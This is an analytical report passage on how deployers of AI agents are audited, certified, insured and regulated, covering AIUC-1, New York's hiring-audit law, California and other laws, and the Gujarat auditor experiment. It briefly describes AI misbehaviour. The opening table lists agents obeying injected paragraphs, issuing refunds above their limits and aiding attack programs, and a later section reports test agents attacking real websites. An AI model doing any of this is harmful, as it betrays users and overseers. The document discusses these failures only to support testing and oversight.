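| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls, safeguards against leaks | The agent gives out another customer's address |
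| Security | Attack tests, monitoring, defences against malicious instructions | A pasted paragraph makes the agent ignore its rules |
| Safety | Outside tests, human review of harmful answers | The agent says a smoking heater is safe |
| Reliability | Tests for invented facts and unauthorised use of tools | The agent invents a returns period or issues a refund above its limit |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval steps, plans for failures, checks on suppliers | Nobody knows who may switch the agent off |
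| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks and other severe misuse | A user gets the agent to help write an attack program |

Certification starts with a decision about which agents to include. AIUC then looks for gaps, helps the company close them and runs the technical tests. An accredited auditor examines the evidence on policies and controls. When Schellman is the auditor, it collects this evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). The British standards body BSI has a similar role, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers only the audit of operational controls. The American accounting firm Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026).

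AIUC-1 certification takes about four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a certified vendor of customer-service agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the technical tests must recur at least every three months. They are far more frequent than most audits, but a vendor that changes its language model the day after a test could still run an untested agent for nearly three months.

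The tests are designed to make an agent fail, using scenarios based on real incidents. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. UiPath, which sells office automation, reports more than 2,000, and KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for an agent it built. A buyer can learn little from these counts without also seeing how many tests of each kind the agent failed.

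AIUC-1's Society area is unusual in a commercial standard because it covers the severe harms that Leicht says the market neglects. But its requirements are looser. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, they require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in both the Safety and Society areas, and he advises buyers to ask what testing took place in each.

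### What reaches the deployer

Most of the certified companies sell agents. Besides ElevenLabs, UiPath and Fin, they include the legal-software company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May. The finance-software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

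KPMG is the clearest example of a deployer that got an agent certified. The agent interviews the firm's staff and turns their expertise into notes that colleagues can use. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that certification does not remove risk and not every agent needs it. KPMG sells advice on AI and was discussing a wider relationship with AIUC, so it had commercial reasons for certification that a retailer lacks.

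In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced what it called the first insurance policy for AI voice agents backed by AIUC-1. The company says the policy can cover mistakes by its customers' agents, such as giving a caller wrong information. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* also reports that the policy can cover the actions of customers' agents. The announcement credits "leading insurers" but does not name them or state the policy's limits or exclusions, so customers cannot tell from it how much protection they would have.

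A retailer that uses an ElevenLabs agent on its phone line should ask whether the policy names it as an insured party or protects only ElevenLabs, whether all ElevenLabs customers share one coverage limit, and whether the policy still applies after the retailer edits the agent's instructions.

The retailer could also get its own agent certified. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are already "up to 75%" of the way to certification, and that one customer, whose agent answers questions about property, finished the process in four weeks. This approach is supply-push, because the checks are built into the software, and insurance is an added reward. One customer is too few to show that deployers want certification, and since the figure is "up to 75%", some agents may be much further from it.

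### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on it. According to Zeltser, the security writer Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also helps companies prepare for its own tests and accredits the auditors. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

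AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when certified agents fail. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose it earns $40,000 from certifying a vendor whose agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, its expected loss is $20,000. If other insurers carry 90% of it, the expected loss falls to $2,000. Either way, AIUC makes more money by certifying the vendor than by turning it away. If the vendor buys a certificate without a policy, AIUC has no insurance loss at all.

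Other insurers may provide a better check. If they paid out heavily on certified agents, they could stop accepting the certificate, which would cost AIUC much more than one fee. But they would need several years of claims to notice that the tests were too easy. Publishing the failure rates, or letting another firm repeat a sample of the tests, would give buyers some protection sooner.

The vendor also largely controls what the certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. A retailer should compare the certified agent and tools with the version and use named in its contract, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

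In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional association of American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). If the AICPA gets a say in who may audit and how, that would answer part of the criticism, though it would not separate the tests from the insurance.

### What happened with cyber insurance

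People similarly hoped that insurers covering hacking would learn which protections worked, require them, and raise the standard of security across the economy. For most of the market's history, the results were disappointing.

Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. The insurers asked applicants about security, but the firm's size, measured by revenue or assets, affected the price most. Some insurers lacked their own data and looked at what competitors charged. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020) reviewed how insurers might improve security and identified market pressures that limited their influence. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security practice less than policymakers and businesses had hoped.

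Scarce data is one reason. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether the retailer's test cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 3%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference within a year, it would need claims records from about 1,500 similar firms that test and 1,500 that don't. Cyber insurers had to collect this kind of data while attackers kept changing their methods and many victims didn't disclose attacks. AI insurers have even fewer years of records, and the agents they insure may change every few months.

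An insurer also learns only from the claims people bring. Andrews reports that the insurer Coalition analysed nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025, and that chatbots featured in 5% of those about web privacy, which is ten claims at most. The claimants complained that chatbots had recorded conversations without consent. An insurer guided by these data would ask the retailer to add a notice to its agent's opening message, but would have no reason to ask whether the agent leaks addresses.

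Competition is the other reason. As long as plenty of insurers want the business, one that demands an expensive test loses customers to competitors that don't. AI insurers already face this pressure. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer did. This helps clients who want cover, but makes it harder for an insurer to insist on a test.

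Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020 and 2021. They raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover firms that did not use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Prices later fell as competition returned. The episode supports the idea that access to cover influences firms more than a discount does, but multi-factor authentication is easier to require than a safety test because it is cheap, an insurer can check it quickly, and it blocks a common kind of attack. AI insurers have no equivalent yet. The closest might be a short standard test for each type of agent, which many insurers would have to adopt together, with legal advice on competition rules.

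### Harms that no policy reaches

A liability policy covers the 70% of the harm that falls on the retailer's customers only if those customers can claim compensation from the retailer. Changing who can claim would require a change in the law.

Policy limits leave most of the largest losses uninsured. A $50 million policy would cover 2.5% of a $2 billion disaster. The largest AI companies want, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo told the Journal that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the American government to cover such losses. If it did so without requiring tests, developers and deployers would have less reason to prevent failures.

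Insurers also struggle with losses that happen at the same time. They can pay for one burned-out warehouse because other warehouses are unlikely to burn on the same day. But if 200 shops use the same agent, one faulty update could cause an incident at all of them. At $800,000 each, an insurer covering all of them would owe $160 million at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, aicentral reports, but he fears a failure in a widely used model that hits thousands of companies. Insurers can limit this risk by excluding AI or setting a low coverage limit, neither of which requires anyone to test the model.

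## Using law to require or reward audits

Legislators and courts can address harm that insurance prices don't reflect. They can require deployers to have their systems audited, give legal protection to deployers that test their systems, or let injured people recover more of their losses so that the deployer bears more of the harm.

The household-goods retailer loses $36,000 a year by testing its customer-service agent, because the test costs $60,000 and saves $24,000. A legal duty to test would change its decision if the fine for not testing, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeded $36,000. A safe harbour, which would protect firms that test from liability, is worth little to a firm that faces little liability. The retailer expects incidents to cost it $60,000 a year (5% of $1.2 million), so even complete immunity could save it no more than the price of the test. The saving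 would be smaller than that because part of the $1.2 million is lost sales, which immunity would not recover. Complete immunity would also leave injured customers without compensation.

| Lever | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How a deployer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be audited | The firms that the law names | Using a covered system | Decide that its system isn't covered, buy a weak audit, or ignore the law and hope nobody checks |
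| Legal protection for firms that test | Nobody, since it is an offer | A test, followed by a lawsuit or investigation | Not test |
| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Harm, and a claim from somebody who noticed it | Pass the cost to a vendor by contract, or have too little money to pay |

### New York City's duty to audit hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most useful case because it binds deployers and several teams have studied it. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer in the city that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for another form of assessment,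 but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through to the next round, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, so employers and vendors would improve their tools to keep applicants.

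For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers during the law's first months. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

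Suppose two shops buy the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, and an interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one, because it gives the interview 40% and the score and references 30% each. Applicants can't see these weights, and the second shop's manager may in practice interview only people with high scores.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit but can't tell whether the law requires one. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use the kind of tool that the law covers, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit but consider it too risky to publish. It may send its notices by email or post, or have put the documents where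 people can't find them.

The 5% is not a compliance rate, because the students had no way to find out how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool and so needed an audit. The 18 employers with audits would be 60% of those that needed one if 30 employers used a covered tool, but 6% if 300 did.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. It concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The account is not neutral, because some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules with civil-society groups and some auditors declined to take part. But the wording of the definition makes the conclusion plausible.

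The interviews also showed that employers that want to comply can have trouble doing so, because the law binds the employer but the vendor usually holds the data and runs the model. The city chose to regulate employers partly because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from either employers or vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, since the law leaves much of that open.

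An employer may also have a good reason not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an audit under a local law. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants' lawyers. At $1,500 a day, the city's fine could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more. In the retailer's inequality, the law raises D, the expected cost of what a test may reveal, for the employers whose tools most need attention.

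### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or about ten, had one of these audits, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because some tracking software only stores applications.

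In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. These reports probably make the tools in use look better than they are, because employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

Applicants often don't state their sex or race, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 176 of 400 women (44%), which gives women a ratio of 0.88. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 50 of them. If all 200 were women, the tool selected 226 of 600 women, or about 38%, and the true ratio is about 0.75. This is the extreme case, but the published ratio would still be 0.88. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after accounting for missing data, the tools could often fall below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

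An audit can also follow the rules exactly without measuring the decision that matters. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

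Some audits used "test data" instead of real applicants' records, or combined data in unexplained ways. Finding and reading the reports took the team hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public collection of them. Employers often overwrote the previous audit when they posted a new one, which makes it hard to see whether a tool is improving.

None of these studies shows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think researchers can't find out under the present rules, since they don't know which employers use the tools.

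### How the city enforced its law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff telephoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells AI audits, so both gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

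The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the employer posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these possible breaches. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review covered some of the most cooperative employers in the city.

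The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. The first point is weak, because a department that relies on complaints and receives few would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for breaches without a complaint, to research why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller found.

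If the retailer faced New York's maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not testing, the expected fine would exceed its $36,000 loss only if the city caught more than about one offender in 15. An employer that watched the city's first two years of enforcement would reasonably expect a much lower chance of being caught.

### California regulates auditors but requires few audits

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires anybody to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The final text of SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement for firms that develop, deploy or operate AI, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows.

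AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and report the results, the limits of the audit and the steps needed to correct any deficiencies. They must keep their records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq.

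SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. An organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result.

An audit under SB 813 brings a deployer only a small legal benefit, and the bill's history shows how far legislators reduced it.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | Who could use it |
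|---|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | Certification of the AI is a full defence | Anyone sued over certified AI |
| Later draft | The court presumes reasonable care unless the injured person shows otherwise | Developers of certified AI |
| Enacted text | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case | Anyone sued over developing, modifying or using AI |

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of the bill offered civil immunity to certified firms. Immunity would have given firms equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the enacted text, a judge or jury may consider the audit and still find against the company.

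Suppose that $1 million of the retailer's $1.2 million loss is compensation, and that an audit raises the retailer's chance of defeating a claim by ten percentage points. With the test in place, the retailer has a 3% chance of an incident each year, so the benefit is worth roughly $3,000 a year. This may be an overestimate, because courts often consider a firm's precautions anyway, and an injured customer's lawyer could ask to see the auditor's findings.

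The retailer's 300 test conversations might not qualify either. A covered audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor might check the retailer's procedures without trying to extract an address. The benefit also applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under the law, and the state is still working out its procedures.

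In a letter to the bill's sponsor, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, objected to this part of the bill. It argued that nobody had defined how a standard becomes "identified", and that firms would feel obliged to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits. It also thought state-designated auditors were premature while methods still differ so much. For high-risk uses, it preferred to require risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves.

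The complaint about undefined standards is sound, since a deployer can't choose an audit for its legal value without knowing which audits count. The alliance's fear of pressure to buy audits is less convincing for ordinary deployers, because a benefit of $3,000 a year won't persuade the retailer to buy a $60,000 test. The law creates no liability solely for failing to follow one of its standards, but it leaves open whether a court may treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness. If courts began to do so, the pressure could become real.

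On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward. The state must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the registry that year (Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December). The order also convened a group of experts, whose recommendations were due by 16 November 2026. Their subjects included placing verifiers inside the companies that build the most powerful models, checking those companies' safety reports, and a "kill switch" verified by the government. Recommendations on these subjects would apply to the company that built the model behind the retailer's agent, not to the retailer.

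### Child-safety audits for chatbot operators

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots (programs that people talk to for company) to have an audit. An operator may have built its chatbot on another company's model, so some operators are deployers in the ordinary sense.

CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) sets out duties for chatbot operators that start on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and summarise its evaluation of each harm listed in the law. It must also undergo independent audits of its compliance. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury, so an auditor who knowingly certifies a false result risks prosecution.

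Two of these choices fix weaknesses in New York's law. The duty depends on the type of product, which outsiders can see, and a substantial change triggers a new assessment without waiting for the next annual audit. A child who suffers actual harm from a breach, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue the operator. The law firm WilmerHale, writing on Mondaq, found no similar right in the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed from that session.

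But the reports are largely hidden. California's Attorney General may ask for one if there is cause, and it then stays confidential. Confidentiality makes operators less afraid of publishing evidence against themselves, but it also prevents parents from comparing chatbots and researchers from repeating the kind of study that exposed the gaps in New York's audits. A reasonable compromise would have been to publish a summary of the tests and failure rates, without the details that would help somebody misuse the chatbot.

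### Europe, Colorado and Texas

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and report the problem. Public bodies and some private firms, such as lenders that score individuals, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

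These duties don't require an independent audit. A deployer can meet them with its own staff, and most makers of high-risk systems may also assess their own products. But the scope is harder to escape than New York's. A maker can argue that its system is exempt because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Software that ranks applicants does profile people, so it is covered regardless of how much weight an employer gives to the score.

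Deployers also have more time to prepare. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A retailer's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk.

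Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI imposed duties on deployers and rewarded those that met them. As passed, it required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system every year. A court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran the programme and did the assessments. A firm that found and cured a breach through testing or internal review also had a defence, provided that it followed a recognised risk framework. The law did not require an outside auditor. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and debate over its duties continued, so the text now in force may differ and is worth checking.

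Texas's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers and deployers and rewards testing more directly. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own breach through testing, including red teaming. The state's Attorney General, who alone enforces the law, must also give the firm 60 days to fix a breach before suing. This lowers D, because a test report that reveals a fault no longer leads directly to a penalty.

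The defence is narrow because the Texas law mainly bans intentional misuse, such as deploying AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. If the retailer's agent gives out an address by accident, the retailer probably hasn't broken this law and so doesn't need the defence. The defence also doesn't stop a customer from suing under other laws, so the retailer has as much reason as before to fear that a test report from March will turn up in a lawsuit in June.

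### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Courts have mostly applied old rules to the first AI cases. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because a company is responsible for the information on its own website.

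The Moffatt case closely resembles the retailer's agent inventing a returns period, and it suggests that the deployer pays even if somebody else built the software. But the tribunal awarded Moffatt only about 812 Canadian dollars (roughly 600 US dollars), including interest and fees. A $60,000 test would have to prevent about 100 such awards to pay for itself. Bad publicity probably cost the airline far more than the award.

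A vendor may be liable as well. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants, after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies he believed used it. Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age discrimination claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

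If the agent theory holds, vendors will have a much stronger reason to test, since applicants to hundreds of employers could bring claims against them over one biased product. The theory would also reach companies that New York City couldn't. Employers remain responsible for their own hiring decisions, so they can't safely leave all the testing to the vendor.

Liability depends on somebody noticing the harm. Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him and how much he had lost, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software scored the application, let alone how it scored others. The notices that Local Law 144 requires could help applicants bring claims, but the students found notices at only 13 of 391 employers.

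### The developers' promises of 2026

AI developers became more willing to accept outside auditors during 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that AI agents being tested for hacking skills attacked the websites of real businesses and governments, and that the heads of leading AI companies then promised to let independent auditors evaluate their models. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

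Illinois had already gone further on 6 July, when its governor signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. The auditor must check whether the company followed its safety plan. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times that the law requires competent auditors but sets up no licence, registry or board to identify them. California's registry addresses that gap only for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law.

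Neither the accord nor the Illinois law binds retailers, hospitals or employers that use AI but don't develop it. Both may help these deployers indirectly if the developer shares what the auditors find. But an auditor who checks a developer's safety plan has no reason to look at a retailer's refund system.

### Rules that would be harder to escape

Most of the evidence on how to design audit laws comes from New York City's hiring law, so it shows more about what goes wrong than about what works. The clearest lesson is that a duty should depend on facts an outsider can check. New York could make its law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result. It could also require every employer above a certain size to file a one-page declaration each year, stating which tools it uses and why any of them is exempt. Failing to file would then be a breach,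 and officials could check doubtful declarations.

The duty should also apply to whoever holds the data. A city may be unable to fine a vendor in another state, but it can forbid local employers from using a tool whose vendor refuses to cooperate with the auditor. The vendor could pay for one test of the features all its customers use, and each employer would then need to check only its own settings and applicants.

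Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Legislators should therefore make the minimum useful. For hiring tools, that means setting requirements that New York does not have. The audit should test the tool at the cut-off the employer uses and show how far missing data could change the result. The employer should file the report in a standard format with a public archive that keeps old versions. If the tool fails, the employer should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to repair and retest it or stop using it.

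Inspectors need to choose some firms at random, including firms that claim to be exempt. If they checked 10% of firms each year and fined offenders $400,000, the retailer would expect to lose $40,000 by not testing, which is more than the test costs. If they checked 1%, the fine would have to exceed $3.6 million to have the same effect, and few legislators would impose that on a shop.

The case for legal protection is based more on reasoning than on results, because the Texas defence is new and California's clause has no settled standards. A narrow protection seems safest. If a firm finds a fault by testing and repairs it by a deadline, nobody should be able to use the test report to obtain a fine or extra damages, but injured customers should still be able to claim compensation. Firms would then be less afraid to test and would still have as much reason to prevent harm.

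Legislators don't need to use the same legal tool for every harm. Liability may be enough when a retailer's AI system invents a returns period, because the customer notices and the retailer can afford to pay. A duty to test is easier to justify when a system produces a biased ranking that applicants never see, or when it could cause a rare disaster that would cost more than the firm owns.

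## Telling real adoption from adoption on paper

Under New York's hiring law, some employers published audits that did not measure how they chose whom to interview. Customer contracts, insurance policies and subsidies can fail similarly, because they often reward a deployer for having a test report. A deployer that wants only the reward has little reason to pay for a good test.

Suppose the household-goods retailer would earn an extra $40,000 a year by showing its corporate customers an independent test report, and the customers would accept any such report. The thorough test costs $60,000, reduces expected losses by $24,000 and adds an expected $5,000 in launch delay costs. Even with the extra profit, the retailer would lose $1,000 by buying it. Another tester charges $10,000 to run a short list of generic prompts. This weaker test removes only 5% of the risk, saving $3,000, and is very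 unlikely to delay a launch. The retailer would gain $33,000 by buying it.

A retailer that bore all the harm its agent did would choose the thorough test instead. That test would save it $80,000 and the weak one $10,000, so it would gain $55,000 from the thorough test and $40,000 from the weak one. Reluctant buyers choose weak tests largely because other people suffer from the faults those tests miss. Customers can counter this by rejecting weak reports, if they can recognise them.

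### Signs of a mild test

A mild test often leaves out the dangerous functions, such as refunds. This is harmless if someone else has tested those functions, in which case the retailer can show a second report.

The report may also describe an outdated version of the agent. Old results cost nothing to reuse and can't hold up the next launch.

A single report with no failed items is hard to interpret, because the agent may be good. A long run of such reports from the same tester is more suspicious. Suppose 40 vendors' agents each leak an address in 0.5% of attempts. In a fair test of 300 attempts, each agent has about a 22% chance of leaking nothing, so about nine of the 40 would get a report with no failures. If all 40 do, the tester is probably using easy conversations. A buyer can ask a tester how many of its clients failed at least one item last year.

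If the retailer changed its agent 12 times in a year and tested it each time, but never delayed or altered a release, either the tests found nothing serious or nobody had the authority to act on them. Asking who can stop a release usually shows which explanation is right. If the retailer never ran a second test because it retired the agent, that is no cause for concern. If the agent is still running on a new model, the retailer probably wanted the first report for one particular contract.

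Price also matters to firms that do buy testing tools. In June, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked 157 people at different organisations what most influenced their choice of an evaluation vendor (*The agent evaluation gap*, 2026). Cost was named by 28%, ease of integration by 27% and accuracy by 24%. The gaps are too small to rank the three reliably, but about three quarters of the respondents put something other than accuracy first.

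### A ladder of measures

Someone judging a campaign can place each deployer on the ladder below, which ranks evidence of adoption from weak to strong.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool installed | Somebody could run a test | Nobody ever runs it |
| Test run | Somebody has results | The prompts are generic or the version is old |
| Fault found | The test can detect something | The fault is trivial, such as a spelling mistake |
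| Fault fixed | Somebody acted on the result | The vendor blocked the exact test conversation and left the cause |
| Deployment changed or stopped | The result outweighed a commercial interest | The release was already late for another reason |
| Test repeated without a subsidy | The deployer, or somebody it depends on, values the test | The second test is milder than the first |
| Fewer incidents | Fewer people come to harm | Staff have stopped recording complaints |

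The number of organisations that install a tool can rise without a rise in the other steps on the ladder. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, in VentureBeat's later surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Over the same month, among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that let automated tests alone approve some changes, or were building towards it, fell from 75% to 56%. The two surveys reached different groups of volunteers, so part of both changes may come from who answered. Even so, a campaigner who counted only installations would have seen progress in a month when firms apparently became less willing to rely on the tests.

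When a test finds no faults, the deployer can check the tester by having some planted. The vendor might, without telling the tester, put ten faults into a test copy of the agent, such as a paragraph that makes it reveal another account's address. A tester who finds five of them probably detects about half of such faults. The tester may find a smaller share of real faults, because people tend to plant faults that are easy to find.

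A drop in incidents is the most important result, but one retailer can't measure it. A retailer with a 5% chance of an incident each year would have none in 19 years out of 20 even without testing. Better testing can also come with better record-keeping, so recorded incidents may rise while the agent gets safer. A programme that covers many deployers should therefore decide what counts as an incident, and who records it, before the first test.

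Most firms don't judge their tests mainly by the harm they prevent. Only 18% of VentureBeat's respondents said their main measure of success for evaluation tools was a reduction in failures, while 36% chose consistency, meaning the same verdict on the same behaviour every time. A test can be consistent and still miss failures, for example because it never tries to extract an address.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

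The best evidence on how to make audits honest comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Since 1996 the state's pollution regulator had relied on outside auditors, who measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sent the regulator an annual report. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Counting audits would have made the scheme look successful.

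The market price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. As with the retailer's $10,000 test, the plant needed a report but had no reason to pay extra for an accurate one.

The researchers and the regulator designed a reform together, according to UChicago Urban Labs. The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes.

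1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the readings.
3. Independent agencies repeated the measurements for a random 20% of the audits.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that supported the study. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did.

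Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms also reported more honestly under the new one. The dishonesty therefore came mainly from the way plants hired and paid auditors, and replacing a few bad auditors would not have fixed it.

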